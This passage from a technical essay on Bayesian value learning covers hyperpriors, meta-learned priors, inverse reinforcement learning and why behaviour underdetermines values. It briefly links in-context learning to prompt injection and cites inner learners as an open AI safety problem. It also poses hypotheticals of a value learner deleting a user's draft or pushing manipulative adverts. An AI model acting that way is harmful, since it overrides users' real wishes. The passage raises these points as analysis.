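| 100 | 0.750 / 0.750 | 0.091 / 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.750 / 0.750 | 0.432 / 0.568 |

With links of 0.9 and 0.3, ten levels are enough that moving the top probability from zero to one changes the probability of q by less than 0.01. With links of 0.999 and 0.001, it takes 2,301 levels. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's own tables include an intermediate case, with links of 0.99 and 0.04 and a limit of 0.8. With ten statements between q and the top, the probability of q is still 0.345 if the top is at zero and 0.914 if it is at one. If a designer adds two or three levels to a value learner, each almost certain to agree with the one above, the choice at the top still determines nearly all of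 the result.

### Coins from an endless line of machines

Savage complained that an endless hierarchy is hard to interpret. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2013) responded with a physical model in *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities*, and their later book describes it in detail. Two machines make trick coins. Coins from machine V₀ land heads with one probability, say 0.9, and coins from machine W₀ with a lower one, say 0.3. An assistant tosses a coin, and q is the claim that it lands heads. If the coin certainly comes from V₀, the probability of q is 0.9.

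In a longer version of the procedure, the assistant draws her coin at random from a pile of coins from V₀ and W₀. A second pair of machines, V₁ and W₁, determines the mixture. The share of V₀ coins equals the probability that a coin from V₁ lands heads, which is again 0.9. So 90% of the pile comes from V₀ and 10% from W₀, and the assistant's coin lands heads with probability 0.84.

The next version adds a supervisor, who makes a pile of V₁ and W₁ coins. A third pair of machines sets the proportions. A coin from the supervisor's pile lands heads with probability 0.84, so the assistant takes 84% of her coins from V₀. Her own coin then lands heads with probability 0.804. From the third pair onwards, the machines are computer simulations, and the designer can add any number of them.

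This proves that the hierarchy is consistent, and it gives every level a plain meaning. Anyone could carry out a finite number of steps and check the result by tossing coins. Atkinson and Peijnenburg stress that 0.804 is not a correction of 0.84, because the two numbers describe different procedures, each of which treats something different as certain. That is a good answer to Savage's complaint about interpretation, but his complaint about realism stands, since few people's doubts resemble a factory with an unlimited supply of machines.

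### The links take over

When the probability chosen at the top level no longer affects the answer, the links alone determine it. Links of 0.8 and 0.4 give a limit of 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or two thirds, instead of 0.75. A designer who adds levels to avoid making a final choice therefore has to choose two numbers at every level.

Errors in these numbers can build up, because the same errors recur at every level. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give a formula for links known only roughly. If the higher link is between 0.88 and 0.92 and the lower one is between 0.28 and 0.32, the limit is between 0.70 and 0.80. The limit is much more sensitive to small errors when the links are close to 1 and 0. Links of 0.999 and 0.001 give a limit of 0.5, but raising the lower link to 0.002 raises the limit to about 0.67.

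Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss this objection. They imagine being accused of exchanging one basic belief for an infinite number of conditional probabilities. Their accuser is a foundationalist, someone who thinks that all justification must start from basic beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. They reply that a basic belief states that something is the case, whereas a conditional probability states only what to expect if something else is the case. They also argue that the conditional probabilities come from observation. Their main example is a bacterium that may or may not have a certain trait. Biologists can measure how often the trait appears in the daughters of mothers with and without it, so nobody can invent probabilities that favour a preferred answer. Anyone who doubts one of these probabilities can support it with a further chain, which turns the single chain into a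 network. Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't mind being called foundationalists, provided that the word covers a view on which distant foundations lose their influence.

This reply works better for bacteria than for values, because a biologist can count daughter cells. The designer of a value learner would need to know, for example, how often people prefer blunt replies when a particular hyperprior is wrong, and there is less to count at each higher level.

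A foundationalist critic makes a sharper objection in *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification*. Suppose the links for the bacteria are 0.99 and 0.02 in every generation, so the probability that the present bacterium has the trait is two thirds. Someone who knows that the links have these values in every generation can deduce the answer in a few lines of algebra, and this finite deduction justifies the answer without an endless series of reasons. Someone who instead tried to justify the answer one generation at a time would always depend on an assumption about an earlier generation that they had not yet justified. The assumption becomes less unreasonable as the chain grows, but no step removes it. The critic accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify a probability for the trait, and adds that a foundationalist can accept this too, because the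 links may themselves rest on basic beliefs.

Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, describe a man called Carl who is brilliant at calculating conditional probabilities but can't understand some of the claims they are about. He can work out the limit of an endless chain, but this doesn't make the claims in the chain his reasons for believing anything. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggested to them that very distant reasons contribute so little that nobody needs access to them. Podlaskowski and Smith answer that a claim nobody has access to is not a reason, so the chain of reasons is no longer infinite.

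The critic's argument about deduction applies to machines, whatever its merits as a theory of justification. No program can store infinitely many separate links, so its designer would have to write a finite rule, such as "0.9 and 0.3 at every level", and the program would calculate 0.75 from that. If the designer had entered 0.75 directly, the assistant would have made the same first prediction. Even without a top level, there is still a fixed starting choice, which is now the rule for the links.

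### How much data reveal about each level

So far, the hierarchy has received no evidence, and the top level has lost its influence only because there are so many levels below it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg distinguish this from the familiar way a prior loses influence as data accumulate. A working value learner has only a few levels but does receive data, so its designer needs to know how much the data can reveal about each level.

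Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot showed in *Information about Hyperparameters in Hierarchical Models* (1981) that data carry less information about hyperparameters at higher levels. The data bear on a higher level only through the level beneath it, and some of the information is lost at each step.

In one example, blunt types again pick blunt replies 80% of the time and gentle types 20%. Blunt types make up 80% of users in community A and 20% in community B. In country X, 80% of communities are like A, and in country Y, 20% are. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 at every level and then sees one user pick a blunt reply.

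| What the assistant is unsure about | Probability after one blunt pick | Information from one pick |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user a blunt type? | 0.80 | 0.278 bits |
| Is the community like A? | 0.68 | 0.096 bits |
| Is the country X? | 0.61 | 0.034 bits |

One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In this example, each level gets about a third as much information as the level below it.

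Even an unlimited number of picks from the same user could not raise the probability of A above 0.8 or that of country X above 0.68. The assistant needs many users to learn about communities and many communities to learn about countries. If the top level describes humanity as a whole, the assistant has only one example to observe, however many people it serves.

A designer's mistake in a starting probability does less harm to the predictions when it is made at a higher level. Suppose the designer sets one of these probabilities at 0.9 when it should be 0.5. If the mistake is about the user's type, the predicted chance of a blunt first pick rises from 0.5 to 0.74. If it is about the community, the prediction rises only to 0.64, and if it is about the country, to 0.59.

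It is also harder to detect. A pick by a new user multiplies or divides the odds on that user's type by 4, but changes the odds on the community by a factor of only about 2.1 and the odds on the country by about 1.6. Further users in the same community add less and less evidence about the country, because they mostly settle which community they belong to. A designer who tests the assistant on thousands of people from one community could correct a bad prior about the community and still have almost no evidence about the country. The mistake would affect the first predictions in every new community in that country.

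### When the hyperprior decides whether an estimate is any good

Results like these encouraged statisticians to pay little attention to the top level. In *Choice of Hierarchical Priors*, Berger and Strawderman (1996) accept that the hyperprior usually matters less than other parts of a model, but show that it can still matter substantially, especially when there are few unknowns for each hyperparameter.

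They studied a standard problem in which each of p unknown quantities, θ₁ to θₚ, is measured once, with noise of known variance σ². In a value learner, each θ could be how much one person likes blunt replies, and each measurement could be a rating from that person. The θs follow a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and variance τ², both unknown, are the hyperparameters. The most common hyperprior gave equal weight to every possible value of both. It is improper, meaning that its weights add up to infinity instead of one.

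Berger and Strawderman judged hyperpriors by whether they lead to an admissible estimator. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator has a lower mean squared error for some true values without having a higher one for others.

The table gives their results for hyperpriors that weight all centres equally. A model can have several centres, such as a separate average for each group of people. The results assume at least three θs, and enough for a posterior to exist.

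| Weight given to each value of τ² | One centre | Two centres | Three or more centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Inadmissible | Inadmissible | Inadmissible |
| In proportion to 1/τ | Admissible | Inadmissible | Inadmissible |
| In proportion to 1/(σ² + τ²) | Admissible | Admissible | Inadmissible |

So the usual choice fails in every column, and it can fail more severely. With one centre and only three people, equal weights for τ² give no posterior, because the resulting weights can't be rescaled to add up to one.

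Berger and Strawderman recommend the last row of the table for general use. For three or more centres, they also recommend replacing the equal weights on the centres with either weights that fall as the centres move away from zero or a prior that uses real knowledge about the centres but loses influence if the data strongly contradict it.

The results show that a routine choice two levels above the data can make an estimator worse than it needs to be. They don't identify the best hyperprior, or show that an admissible one will suit a particular population, because admissibility is a low standard. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 5 is admissible, since no other estimator can match it when every true value is 5.

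A proper hyperprior, whose weights add up to one, always avoids inadmissibility in this problem. Brewer (2026) shows in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that, for a common class of models, choosing a hyperprior amounts to assuming how some function of the unknown quantities is distributed. In the example, that function could be the average of everyone's values. Berger and Strawderman encouraged statisticians to base proper hyperpriors on careful judgement of this kind, but observed that people rarely did so for hyperparameters.

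## Networks that learn their prior from many tasks

A designer who does not trust their own choice of hyperprior can instead use meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that a network with memory will come to behave like a Bayesian if it learns to predict well across the tasks. Its prior will be the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn.

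### From good prediction to Bayes' theorem

The assistant with blunt and gentle replies can serve as an example again. Suppose the designer writes a simulator in which 20% of users are blunt types, who pick the blunt reply 80% of the time. The rest are gentle types, who pick it 20% of the time. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator chooses a user's type at random and keeps it hidden from the network.
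2. The simulated user makes a series of picks.
3. Before each pick, the network gives a probability that it will be blunt, based on the latest pick and a memory of the earlier ones. The memory starts in the same state for every user.
4. The network's loss on each pick is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the user then picked, so confident mistakes cost the most.
5. After a batch of users, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss.

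Of every 1,000 simulated users, 320 start with a blunt pick: 160 of the 200 blunt types and 160 of the 800 gentle types. Of these 320, 128 blunt types and 32 gentle types then pick a blunt reply again, which makes 160, or exactly half. The network can't distinguish among the 320, because they all have the same history, so it must give one probability for all of them. If a share q of them pick a blunt reply next and the network gives this a probability of p, its average loss is

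−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. After one blunt pick, the best prediction is therefore 0.5. The same count for users with two blunt picks gives 0.68.

A Bayesian with a value prior of 0.2 makes the same predictions. Its probability for the blunt type is 0.5 after one blunt pick and 0.8 after two, so its probability that the next pick is blunt is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 after one and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after two.

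Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short general proof. Write ψ(τ) for how often task τ comes up in training and τ(x) for the probability that it produces the sequence x. Across all tasks, x then has the probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x)

This is the formula for a Bayesian's predictions, with ψ as the prior. The expected loss of any other predictor ρ exceeds that of ξ by

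Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x) / ρ(x))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ and ξ assign the same probability to every sequence. So only the Bayesian mixture minimizes expected loss.

The designer has therefore set the prior without writing it down, by making 20% of the simulated users blunt types. If only 1% had been blunt types, training would have favoured a network that behaves as if its prior were 0.01. The update rule also comes from training, because this loss function favours the way of responding to picks that matches Bayes' theorem.

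After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes as a user makes picks. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is (h + 1) / (n + 2), so an ideal memory needs to hold only the two counts. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and found that the pattern of its memory states closely resembled a grid of such counts. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory, however powerful, cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor, because the right prediction depends on what came before.

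The proof identifies the best predictor, but training may not find it. According to Genewein and colleagues, some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the Bayesian predictions, and training must reach that setting.

### Comparing trained networks with exact answers

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 kinds of task simple enough for them to compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour. In ten of these, the network predicted coin tosses, three-way outcomes, or numbers from exponential or bell-shaped distributions. The other four were bandit problems, in which the network had to collect as much reward as possible while learning which of two levers gave more. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the simulator drew new hidden quantities for each episode from a known prior.

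Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each kind of task, from different random starting weights, and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes. For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the optimal agent the same observations and measured the divergence between their predictions. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because different choices can be equally good. The trained networks' behavior was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the optimal agents. Networks that could use only a short window of recent observations did much worse.

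Two systems can behave alike and still work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states, using the computer science concept of simulation. One machine simulates another if every state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, so that the same inputs lead to corresponding states and the same outputs. Since exact matches were unlikely, they trained a small additional network to translate between the two sets of states, then measured how far the translated states and their outputs were from the originals.

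The optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the optimal agents accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. An optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are equal. A network may be in a different state after each history, so that one state of the optimal agent corresponds to more than one state of the network.

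Some of the structural evidence is weaker than it looks, because untrained networks often gave similar results. To compare states, Mikulik and colleagues reduced each network's memory, which holds 64 or 512 numbers, to between two and four dimensions. These dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the memory of trained networks and 93% to 98% in that of untrained ones. The translated states of untrained networks were also often about as close to the originals as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network already gives almost every history its own state. The outputs are therefore better evidence that training produced a Bayesian computation.

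The ten networks for each task developed differently at first, then converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues take this as confirmation that Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point of training, a state that further training leaves unchanged. A network that already makes the best predictions for its task distribution can't lower its expected loss by changing them. For a value learner, this means that more training on the same simulated users won't correct a mistake in the simulator. If 20% of simulated users are blunt but 60% of real users are, longer training only brings the network's prior closer to 20%.

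Genewein and colleagues later tried a harder problem, in which a coin's bias changes abruptly at hidden moments. They trained several designs, including transformers, the design behind most language models, on sequences of 256 tosses. The best run of nearly every design came close to the exact Bayesian algorithm for its training distribution, although some designs trained less reliably than others. These early networks were small and their tasks artificial, but the experiments remain valuable because researchers could compute the right answer and compare the networks' output with it.

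### A prior over rewards, learned from demonstrations

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applied meta-learning to values. A few demonstrations usually fit many reward functions, especially if the reward depends on every pixel of an image. Earlier researchers had often dealt with this by choosing a few relevant features by hand. Xu and colleagues wanted the system to use other tasks to learn which reward functions were plausible.

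Their method, MandRIL, uses a neural network to calculate rewards. For each training task, it starts from shared weights θ and adjusts them to fit a few demonstrations:

φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

L is the loss on those demonstrations, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α is the step size. The method then tests the adjusted weights φ on other demonstrations of the same task and changes θ so that φ does better on them. Over many tasks, θ becomes a starting point from which a few steps lead to a good reward function.

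This starting point works like a prior, because a few small steps can't take the weights far from θ. For a simple class of models, adjusting from θ finds exactly the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues say this equivalence is only a coarse approximation for deep networks.

They first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a set of small maps seen from above. Each task used three objects from a collection of 100, one as the goal and two as obstacles, which allows 161,700 combinations. The demonstrator also preferred some kinds of ground to others. From a few demonstrations on one map, the system had to infer a reward function and then apply it to a new map with the same objects in different places.

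MandRIL did better than the alternatives when there were few demonstrations, even with objects that had never appeared in training. With 20 or more demonstrations, a network that learned each task from scratch did equally well. The researchers also tried a recurrent network with memory, the design covered by Ortega and colleagues' theory. It did badly on new tasks, so training may not find a useful solution even when a Bayesian optimum exists.

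The second test took place in simulated houses, where the system had to navigate to a target or carry an object from one place to another. The experiment used 1,004 training tasks, 236 test tasks in the same houses and 173 in new ones. The table gives success rates after five demonstrations.

| Method | Same houses: carrying | Same houses: navigating | New houses: carrying | New houses: navigating |
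|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Starting from a reward function that fits all training tasks on average | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Learning each task from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

MandRIL helped most with carrying, the harder task. Training on other tasks did not automatically help, since the averaged starting point did worse than no prior experience. MandRIL instead optimised for how well the system does after adapting to a task.

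In the overall success rates that Xu and colleagues report, MandRIL beats learning from scratch by 77.3% to 65.4% in the same houses and by 82.6% to 76.5% in new ones. MandRIL's overall rates look too high. Every other method's rates are consistent with navigation making up about 50% of the tasks in the same houses and 68% in new ones. With those shares, MandRIL's overall rates would be about 72% and 80%, which would roughly halve its advantage.

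The method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Tasks with new objects and new houses departed somewhat from that distribution, but they still involved the same kinds of goal. MandRIL uses the same model of the human throughout, in which a demonstrator follows a path with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along the path. It can learn which rewards are likely, and more demonstrations can move it further from its starting point, but it cannot learn that someone makes a kind of mistake that the formula leaves out.

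### What each extra task is worth

Jonathan Baxter analysed the benefit of related tasks long before these experiments. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020; first published in 1998) formally defines learning to learn. A system learns to learn if, after enough examples of enough tasks, it can with high probability find good solutions to new tasks from the same environment, his term for a source of related tasks.

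The fullest treatment is in Baxter (2011), *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, originally from 2000. The designer supplies a family of hypothesis spaces, each of which is a set of possible solutions, and the system looks for one space that suits the whole environment. One application is a neural network in which all tasks share the same features, and each task combines them in its own way. The number of examples needed per task then grows in proportion to

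a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a measures how hard one task is when the right features are known, and b measures how many sets of features are possible. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, the formula gives 1,010 for one task, 110 for ten and 20 for a hundred. The tasks share the cost of finding the features, but each still has to pay its own 10. For the features to work on new tasks as well, the number of training tasks must also grow in proportion to b.

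In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019), another work from the 1990s, Baxter gives a version with an explicit hyperprior. There the true prior is a fact about the environment, and the learner has a list of candidate priors that includes it. The information needed per task approaches

a′ + b′ log(n) / n

where a′ is the amount needed by someone who already knows the true prior, and b′ measures the range of candidates near it. If the learner already knows the true prior, extra tasks bring no benefit.

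Suppose the hyperprior covers a finite list of priors and gives the true one probability w. The learner's probability for all the data is then at least w times the probability that the true prior gives them. Its total loss can therefore exceed that of a learner who knew the true prior by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however many tasks there are. There is no such limit if w is zero. If w is one in a thousand, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits in total, which shrinks to 0.1 bits per task when spread over a hundred tasks.

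This argument holds only if the true prior is on the list. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the error on new tasks without that assumption. They hold for any source of tasks, provided that the tasks are all drawn independently from it. Anastasia Pentina and Christoph Lampert proved such a bound with a hyperprior in 2014, and Ron Amit and Ron Meir proved another in 2018.

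The simplest version treats each task as one observation. The designer fixes a hyperprior P over candidate priors in advance. The system tries each candidate on every task, learning from part of the data and measuring its error, between 0 and 1, on the rest. It then chooses new probabilities Q for the candidates, called a hyperposterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on a new task ≤ average error so far + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

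KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, so the penalty grows as the data move the system further from the hyperprior. If the system settles on one candidate whose probability under the hyperprior was w, the divergence is ln(1/w). The table gives the penalty for δ = 0.05.

| Tasks seen | Chosen prior had a probability of 1 in 1,000 | Chosen prior had a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 |
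|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The bound is nearly useless with ten tasks, but with 10,000, a hyperprior a thousand times less favourable would barely change it. If the hyperprior gave the chosen prior a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite and there would be no bound.

The 2014 and 2018 bounds also include a penalty for limited data within each task that adding more tasks can't remove by itself. Like the theorem on merging opinions, a bound on errors in predicting clicks does not cover what people value.

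### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, seems to rule out such gains. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged with equal weight over every possible function from inputs to answers, counting errors only on inputs that were not in the training data.

Suppose a user wants either blunt or gentle replies on each of four topics: code, health, money and cooking. There are 16 possible combinations of preferences. The assistant learns that its user wants blunt replies about code and health. Four of the 16 combinations fit this evidence, and two of those four include blunt replies about money. If all 16 are equally likely, any guess about money is right half the time, so an assistant that expects people to be consistent across topics does no better than one that expects them to be inconsistent.

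The same thing happens with many users if every possible combination of their preferences has equal weight. Even if a thousand earlier users wanted blunt replies on every topic, that would not help the assistant predict the next user's preferences, because each person's preferences would be independent of everyone else's. A network trained under this equal weighting would learn to predict 0.5 for every topic it had not yet seen.

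The result changes if the equal weights apply to populations instead. A population here is a set of 16 proportions, one for each kind of user, and all users come from the same unknown population. After a thousand users who want blunt replies on everything, the probability that the next one does too is 1,001/1,016, or about 0.985. The assistant still favours no population at the start, but it can learn about new users from old ones because it assumes they all come from the same population.

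Baxter's results and the PAC-Bayes bounds both assume that future users will come from the same source as past ones, so they don't conflict with Wolpert's theorem. This assumption replaces one about which values are likely. It is often easier to defend, but a designer can't verify it from training tasks alone.

### Users unlike those in training

If a new user does not come from that source, a well-trained network fails in the same way as a Bayesian with the wrong prior. The table compares two ideal networks by their predicted probability that the next pick will be blunt. One was trained only on users whose rate of blunt picks is 0.8 (20% of them) or 0.2 (the other 80%), and the other on users whose rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

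| Picks so far | Trained on two rates | Trained on all rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blunt out of 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 16 blunt out of 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 12 blunt out of 20 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 10 blunt out of 20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The network with narrower training predicts slightly better for users whose true rate is 0.8, as in the first two rows. But it does much worse for someone who picks blunt replies about half the time, and a difference of two picks out of 20 can move its prediction from 0.32 to 0.79.

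Broad training does little harm here because the only unknown is a single rate. With preferences on many topics, giving every combination equal weight would make Wolpert's result apply again, and the network would learn nothing about one topic from another. The designer has to choose training tasks varied enough to include real users but regular enough that preferences on one topic help predict those on another.

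Genewein and colleagues observed this inherited error in networks they trained on one pattern of hidden changes and tested on another. For one of the training patterns, the networks did about as well on the new pattern as the exact Bayesian algorithm with the same mistaken prior.

They also found an error that comes from the networks themselves. Networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses did worse, compared with the exact algorithm, as the test sequences grew longer, up to 4,096 tosses. An assistant trained on short simulated conversations could have the same problem with a user who stays for years, even if that user's values were well represented in training.

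Ortega and colleagues say that meta-learning depends on skilful task design, and that they know of no adequate formal language for describing what a set of tasks will teach. As one partial remedy, they suggest changing how often each task appears in training according to how well the network does on it, which can produce more cautious behaviour. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, observes that meta-learning has shifted the engineering problem from building a model that learns to building a model of learning itself. In value learning, this means that designers choose a prior by choosing a population of simulated or recorded people to train the network on.

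A designer can also limit how much the system relies on that population, as CODuel does when its population prior predicts badly. This only partly protects unusual users, because CODuel tests the prior on people who have finished their sessions, not on the new user.

### Language models as meta-learners

Training a language model to predict the next piece of text uses the same logarithmic loss. Each document resembles a task, with an unstated subject, author and purpose, and the preceding text serves as the model's memory. Genewein and colleagues argue that this helps explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. On this account, the examples are evidence about what kind of document the model is processing.

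Bayesian behavior in language models is harder to test than in the coin experiments, because nobody can calculate the ideal Bayesian predictions for ordinary text. Researchers can instead give a model an artificial problem with a known answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a flight-booking task, and a language model without special training agreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant only slightly more often than chance.

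That result counts against the idea that language models are good Bayesians about any problem in their prompt, but it doesn't refute the theory. Training on text would at best produce a Bayesian whose prior reflects text, and that prior may differ greatly from the ideal assistant's prior over travellers. A low score could come from a different prior, poor updating or both. Agreement was much higher after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which fits the view that the choice of training tasks matters a great deal.

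If a language model treats its context as evidence about what to do, anyone who can add text to that context can influence it. Genewein and colleagues think the mechanisms behind in-context learning are plausibly the same ones that make models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. A value learner of this kind would need to judge whose text is evidence of its user's wishes, and the training tasks would have to teach that too.

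Meta-learning can also happen when nobody has set up separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a system that learns from one endless stream of data but has only finitely many memory states, so it must return to at least one of them again and again. Each return in effect starts a new episode, with the same memory but possibly a different hidden situation, much like a new simulated user. Training on the stream can then produce a learner inside the system, whose prior comes from how the stream happens to divide into episodes. Ortega and colleagues warn that designers can't easily control what such a system learns, and they call the undesirable behaviour that might result an open problem in AI safety.

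## Learning how human behaviour reflects human values

MandRIL could learn which rewards were likely, but it used a fixed formula for how people act on them. If that formula is wrong, more demonstrations can make a learner more confident in the wrong values. An obvious remedy is to learn the formula from behaviour too. This is harder than learning a prior, because behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they choose, and neither is observed directly.

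*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that attributes such behaviour to impatience might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

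A learner has no independent way to check what it infers about a person's values, because the person's choices, words and facial expressions are all behaviour, and the learner needs a human model to interpret any of them. Ordinary facts usually allow such a check; for example, someone who distrusts a weather forecast can wait to see whether it rains.

### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A reward function R gives scores between −1 and 1, and a policy π covers every situation the person might face. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows π perfectly, so the difficulty is not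 a shortage of data.

Suppose that a rational planner p with reward R explains the behaviour. Define the anti-rational planner −p as the one that does for any reward function what p would do for its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

so a person who wants the exact opposite and always chooses badly would behave in the same way. So would a person whose planner ignores reward and returns π whatever they want. For a user who always picks the blunt reply, the three explanations are:

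| How the user chooses | Reward for blunt / gentle | What the user picks |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the reply with the higher reward | 1 / −1 | Blunt |
| Takes the reply with the lower reward | −1 / 1 | Blunt |
| Takes the blunt reply regardless of reward | Anything | Blunt |

For any reward function and any policy, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

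The ambiguity can arise even when people are not anti-rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his manner that he has the tens. Calling is sensible in both cases, although her reward function in one is the exact negative of her reward function in the other.

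A similar ambiguity affects how a machine treats people. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may have wanted the product, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. A machine that assumes they wanted it has a reason to show more such advertisements.

A machine can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Suppose an assistant must send a blunt or a gentle reply, and the user's reward is 1 for one and −1 for the other, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. Always sending the blunt reply risks a loss of 2 compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

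### Why more behaviour does not help

Bayes' theorem compares two explanations of the evidence x through their odds:

P(p₁, R₁ | x) / P(p₂, R₂ | x) = [P(x | p₁, R₁) / P(x | p₂, R₂)] × [P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. If both pairs produce the same policy, each observation is equally probable under either pair, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

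In the earlier examples, users did not always pick the same kind of reply, and the result still holds. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that its user prefers blunt replies, and considers three kinds of user. Sensible users (90%) pick their preferred version 80% of the time, contrary users (5%) pick theirs 20% of the time, and habitual users (5%) pick blunt replies 80% of the time whatever they prefer. The user then picks the blunt reply 800 times out of 1,000.

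| Way of choosing | Prefers | Prior probability | Chance of a blunt pick | Probability after 1,000 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Blunt | 0.18 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Sensible | Gentle | 0.72 | 20% | About 0 |
| Contrary | Blunt | 0.01 | 20% | About 0 |
| Contrary | Gentle | 0.04 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Habitual | Blunt | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Habitual | Gentle | 0.04 | 80% | 0.15 |

The evidence rules out two explanations and leaves the relative probabilities of the other four unchanged. The probability that the user prefers blunt replies rises from 0.2 to 0.70 and stays there, however many more picks follow. If the designer had assumed that all users are sensible, that probability would have risen almost to 1. Two designers who disagree about how common contrary users are will keep disagreeing about what the user wants, even once they make the same predictions about every future pick.

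Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities that more evidence can resolve. A person who follows the same route every day reveals little about how they value the places they never visit, but watching them in other surroundings helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learner's inferences carry over to new environments if actions have sufficiently different effects across the observed ones, even when the learner can't fully determine the reward function. Such results assume a known model of the human. If the planner is also unknown, the reversed pair explains the behaviour in each new environment equally well.

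### A preference for simple explanations

When countless explanations fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. A learner could do the same by giving simpler pairs a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not single out the true pair.

They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Given the simplest pair that explains someone's behaviour, a few extra lines of code can apply the planner to the reward function to produce the person's policy. A few more lines turn that policy into a planner that ignores reward, which treats the person as having no values. Another short addition instead produces a reward function that awards 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, together with a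 planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This explanation treats every mistake as exactly what the person wanted. Both degenerate explanations are therefore almost as short as the simplest one possible, in any programming language that can express these basic steps briefly.

Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds even less complexity, because a program that looks for the highest score is about as long as one that looks for the lowest. If one is a few symbols shorter in some programming language, the difference is due to the language and isn't evidence about the person.

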